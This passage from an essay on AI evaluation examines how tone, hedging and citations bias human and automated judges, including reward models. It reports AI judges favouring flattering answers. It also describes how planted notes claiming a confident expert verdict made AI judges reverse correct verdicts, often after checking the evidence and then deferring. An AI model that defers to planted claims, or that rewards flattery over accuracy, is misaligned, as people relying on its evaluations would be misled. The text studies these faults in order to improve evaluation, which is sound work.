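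Evaluators can instead leave the answers unchanged and try to make raters less dependent on style, for example by giving them a rubric, a list of criteria to score. Hou and colleagues point out that many evaluations barely say how raters should judge, and that even experts can be lazy about citations. They recommend explicit criteria for citation quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset in which people score presentation separately from logical structure and bias, each from 0 to 10, so that they can record that they liked the layout in its own score.

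Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that they judge it separately. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers barely lowered their ratings for seriously wrong answers, even when voting on accuracy alone. Automated judges have a similar problem. Feuer and colleagues gave four of them a rubric covering correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then asked for an overall verdict. Across the systems they tested, overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness. The better systems may have been better at both, so this doesn't prove that the judges ignored correctness. But an evaluator who cares most about accuracy would do better to fix the weight of each criterion in advance and calculate the overall score herself, though her weights may not match the priorities of the people who will use the system.

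Wu and Aji found that expert raters are better at catching serious mistakes, but experts are scarce and expensive. Evaluators therefore tend to collect few expert votes, which makes the win rate less precise. Even experts may not have time to open 20 sources.

Giving raters access to the sources lets them check claims, but participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Hou and colleagues suggest tools that display the relevant passage of a source, so that raters don't have to search for it. An evaluator could also require raters to mark whether each claim has support before they vote. This would take time, and a system could still mislead raters by quoting only the evidence on one side.

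Separate fact-checking allows a person or program to check claims without seeing the answer's tone or citations. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an automated checker that splits a sentence into individual claims and compares each with the wider literature. It can still miss important evidence, misread what it finds, or fail to check a narrow claim in a long sentence. The separated claims must also keep the answer's hedges, since "may shorten colds" can be true when "shortens colds" is false.

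Fact-checking doesn't measure whether an answer is clear or relevant, so it works best alongside preference votes. With both, an evaluator can count how often raters chose the less accurate answer in a pair, and check whether they did so more often when that answer sounded more confident. This would still be a correlation, but unlike a win rate alone, it would connect votes to mistakes.

### Asking raters to guess the author

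Asking raters which answer came from the AI system measures how well the blinding worked, though it doesn't remove any bias. Raters who can't tell should be right half the time. In the Stack Overflow study, participants were right 81% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the AI's answer, they recognised it in about 62% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the other 38%.

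Asking raters to guess which answer came from the AI takes little effort, but if the question comes too early, they will start looking for clues, which can bias their votes. Asking it about a few new pairs after the last vote avoids this. The guesses are hard to use for correcting the win rate. If raters who identified the system preferred its answers less often, they might be prejudiced against AI, or they might have assumed that the worse answer was the machine's and been right because those answers were bad.

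### A randomised test of citations

To measure how many votes a system gains from its citations, which none of these methods can do, the evaluator needs several versions of each answer. In this invented example, she keeps the wording of each system answer fixed and prepares one version with its own citations, one with no citations, and one with irrelevant citations in the same places. She randomly chooses which version appears in each comparison and keeps the reference answers, instructions and pool of raters the same.

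| Version of the system's answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own citations | 68% |
| Irrelevant citations | 66% |
| No citations | 61% |

The system's citations add seven percentage points to its win rate. Irrelevant citations add five, so the presence of citations accounts for five of the seven points and their relevance for the other two. The split is nearly the same in log-odds, where presence accounts for about 70% of the total effect instead of 71%.

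This calculation assumes that the three versions differ only in their citations. If an answer says "as [3] explains", removing the number leaves an odd sentence, and part of the five points would then reflect the awkward wording. The irrelevant sources also have to look as respectable as the real ones. If the system cites medical journals and the replacements are blogs, the two points partly measure the reputation of the sources. Shuffling the system's own sources among its answers would avoid this, if the questions are different enough for the shuffled sources to be irrelevant.

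Raters must also judge each comparison independently. A rater who sees two versions of the same answer may work out what the experiment is about. A rater who opens an irrelevant source may distrust every later citation, including the real ones. Showing each rater the same kind of version for every question would keep such discoveries from affecting ratings of the other versions, but differences between raters would then add noise.

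Even if these assumptions hold, the five points don't directly measure style bias. Irrelevant citations don't help readers check a claim, so the votes they win are undeserved, but the system's real citations do help, so some of the votes they win may be deserved. The experiment shows only that raters would have given the system most of those votes whether or not its sources were good.

The two-point difference for relevance could also come from a strong reaction by a few raters. Suppose that 20% of raters open a source and the others can't tell relevant citations from irrelevant ones. The system's win rate among that 20% must then be ten points higher with its own citations to account for the whole difference. Recording clicks would help an evaluator distinguish raters who don't care about relevance from those who never open the sources.

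Such a test needs many votes. With 1,000 comparisons per version, the margin of error on each difference is about four points, so the effect of relevance could be anywhere from −2 to +6. The evaluator would need about 1,450 comparisons per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points, and about 8,700 for an effect of two points. These figures assume independent votes and no ties.

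### Crossing tone with accuracy

An evaluator could randomise tone as well as citations, but a hedge is harder to remove than a citation because it is often part of the claim. "Vitamin C may shorten colds" and "Vitamin C shortens colds" make different claims, and a rater who prefers one may be judging the evidence correctly. The experiment therefore needs both correct and wrong answers, each in a direct and a hedged version.

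In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this design to test reward models. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. This ranking would also be a sensible standard for human raters.

### Automated judges and hedged answers

An automated judge can compare every pair in both orders, and its ratings aren't affected by fatigue or a wish to impress others. But many automated judges are trained on human votes, so they may learn the same biases.

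Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard, on questions about general knowledge and mathematics. The hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answers were hedged, the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. Zhou and colleagues had found that one reward model gave hedged replies low scores, and these results show that newer models have the same problem.

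The researchers corrected the models without retraining them. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, *h*. The researchers averaged these vectors over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. Subtracting one average from the other gave the direction in which hedging moves the vector, and they scaled this to a length of 1 to obtain *p*. For any new answer, they then removed the part of *h* that lies in that direction:

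$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the correction removes that part completely. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). The model then calculates its score from the corrected vector as usual.

After this correction, all five models penalised hedges less. They still scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions where that ranking had been wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The correction seems to have removed a general penalty on hedging while leaving the models' ability to rank answers correctly mostly intact.

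The correction can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well a model's preferred label matched the answer's accuracy. A full correction for confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. An evaluator would therefore need to test the correction on her own judge, and she would need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't usually provide for proprietary models. Since most of these tests used questions with one definite answer, the correction may work less well on long answers that hedge only some claims.

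### Where automated judges and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared automated judges with people on five other style features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double rewriting described above to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, they took the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs. The automated judges were four reward models and three general language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

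The judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that was ordinary disagreement about which answer is better, but some differences were too one-sided to be noise. The general language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The reward models may have exaggerated patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used list formatting, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a style feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices but at +0.36 with a reward model's.

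Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with an exaggerated style feature was the rejected one. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Disagreement rose slightly for flattery and list formatting, apparently because the models had not overvalued those features before retraining. A developer who penalises a style feature without first measuring the bias towards it may therefore create a bias against it.

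### Automated judges and citations

The evidence on citations comes mainly from Hou and colleagues, who had four open language models judge the same pairs of scientific answers as human researchers. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained to judge answers. The instructions were to judge answers on relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the sources.

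The table compares the models' SciArena results with the researchers', again in percentage points per standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Judge | Number of citations | Diversity of sources | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama | −2.1 | +7.5 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +1.4* | +5.2 | +11.1 | +13.5 |
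| Qwen | −0.4* | +6.2 | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | −12.8 | +7.0 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed in how they weighed the number of citations. Replacing Gemma with Skywork could therefore noticeably change the win rate of a system that cites heavily. The three general models also favoured long answers, while the researchers did not. When Hou and colleagues told the models to ignore length, at most about 3% of their decisions changed, so a simple instruction is unlikely to remove this preference.

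These are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the 169 pairs from ResearchQA. They randomly picked one answer in each pair and altered its reference list, leaving its text and citation numbers unchanged. In separate tests, they changed the publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, shuffled the words in each title, and swapped the web addresses among the references.

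Changing the years or titles made all four models less likely to prefer the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, so the models responded to the content of the reference lists. But their preferences may not have depended on whether the references were real. Wrong past years lowered preference more than future years did, even though a future date is clearly wrong. Perhaps the past years made the sources look out of date, or the models had learned some of the papers' real dates in training.

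Swapping the web addresses had the smallest effect, between 2.0 and 4.0 points, and it was significant for only two of the models. Yet this change would inconvenience readers the most, because clicking on a reference would take them to a different paper. A judge that can't open links can assess only the text of the address, so an evaluator who used one of these models would probably not find out that a system's links led to the wrong pages.

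Feuer and colleagues tried to exploit judges' preference for answers with sources more directly. Other researchers had reported that language models treat references as a sign of quality even when the references are irrelevant. If so, a developer could raise a system's score by adding references. In one test, Feuer and colleagues appended real references on the general subject of the question. In the other, they chose five to seven references to fit GPT-4's answer and spread them through the text.

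Both attempts lowered the system's score with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, by 49% in the first test and 48% in the second, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. This is strong evidence against the idea that automated judges reward any citation. It is weaker evidence about systems that find sources before writing, because the researchers added references to answers that had been written without them. The benchmark also includes many programming questions, where a formal bibliography looks out of place.

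The same judge lowered scores much less for factual errors. The system's score fell by only 13% when the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, but by 96% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in a rude, sarcastic tone. A long answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful, and few people would want a sarcastic assistant. Still, an evaluation that lowers scores nearly four times as much for added references as for an important factual error is not a good measure of accuracy.

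### Judges that can gather evidence

Hou and colleagues recommend letting automated judges open the sources, which might help them do better. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to evidence protects a judge from a confident false claim. Their judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software, moving a database or checking claims on the web. The judges could inspect the agents' work and use tools to examine the results.

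Each judge assessed a task three times without a note and three times with one, and the researchers took the majority verdict from each set of three. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. It reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. The effect appeared in all four judges, including two versions of Claude, and on all five sets of tasks.

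In a more detailed test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note containing "definitely" had the largest effect, followed by "likely", "appears" and "might". Attributing the claim to an expert had more effect than attributing it to another AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. This pattern resembles the confidence heuristic in people, but the judge could check the claim and usually did. In 67% to 75% of the Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

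Brown and colleagues tested agent tasks, not cited answers, and the false claim came from a supposed reviewer instead of the answer. The claim had roughly half as much effect when they placed it in the middle of the agent's own record of its work. A confident answer might therefore influence a judge less than a confident reviewer does, but this needs to be tested separately.

Simple safeguards helped only partly. Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each criterion reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced them to 5%, but it also reduced how often a correct note led the judge to fix its own wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

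### Checking an automated judge against people

Evaluators usually test an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with human votes. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Kishore and colleagues (2026) examine this practice for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to research questions. They compare the benchmark's results with human preferences for whole systems and for individual answers, and study how the raters' expertise affects the comparison. They recommend that evaluators pay closer attention to which measures they test, who the raters are and how they report the results.

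A judge can rank two systems correctly while making many mistakes about individual answers. Suppose that system A gives the better answer to 60 questions out of 100 and system B to the other 40. A judge that picks the better answer 65% of the time, with random mistakes, would prefer A in 53 cases (39 of the 60 and 14 of the 40), so it would still rank the systems correctly. Style bias is more dangerous because its mistakes favour one side. If a second judge is right on 80% of the questions but all 20 of its mistakes favour B because B sounds more confident, it would prefer A only 40 times and rank the systems in the wrong order, even though it is right more often than the first judge.

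Human votes are also an imperfect standard for detecting an automated judge's biases. If people and the judge both prefer confident mistakes, closer agreement between them will make the judge look better without making it more accurate. Hou and colleagues warn that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide its particular biases. A more direct test is to give the judge answers with known faults, such as a false claim in a confident tone or a citation to the wrong page, and see whether its verdict changes.
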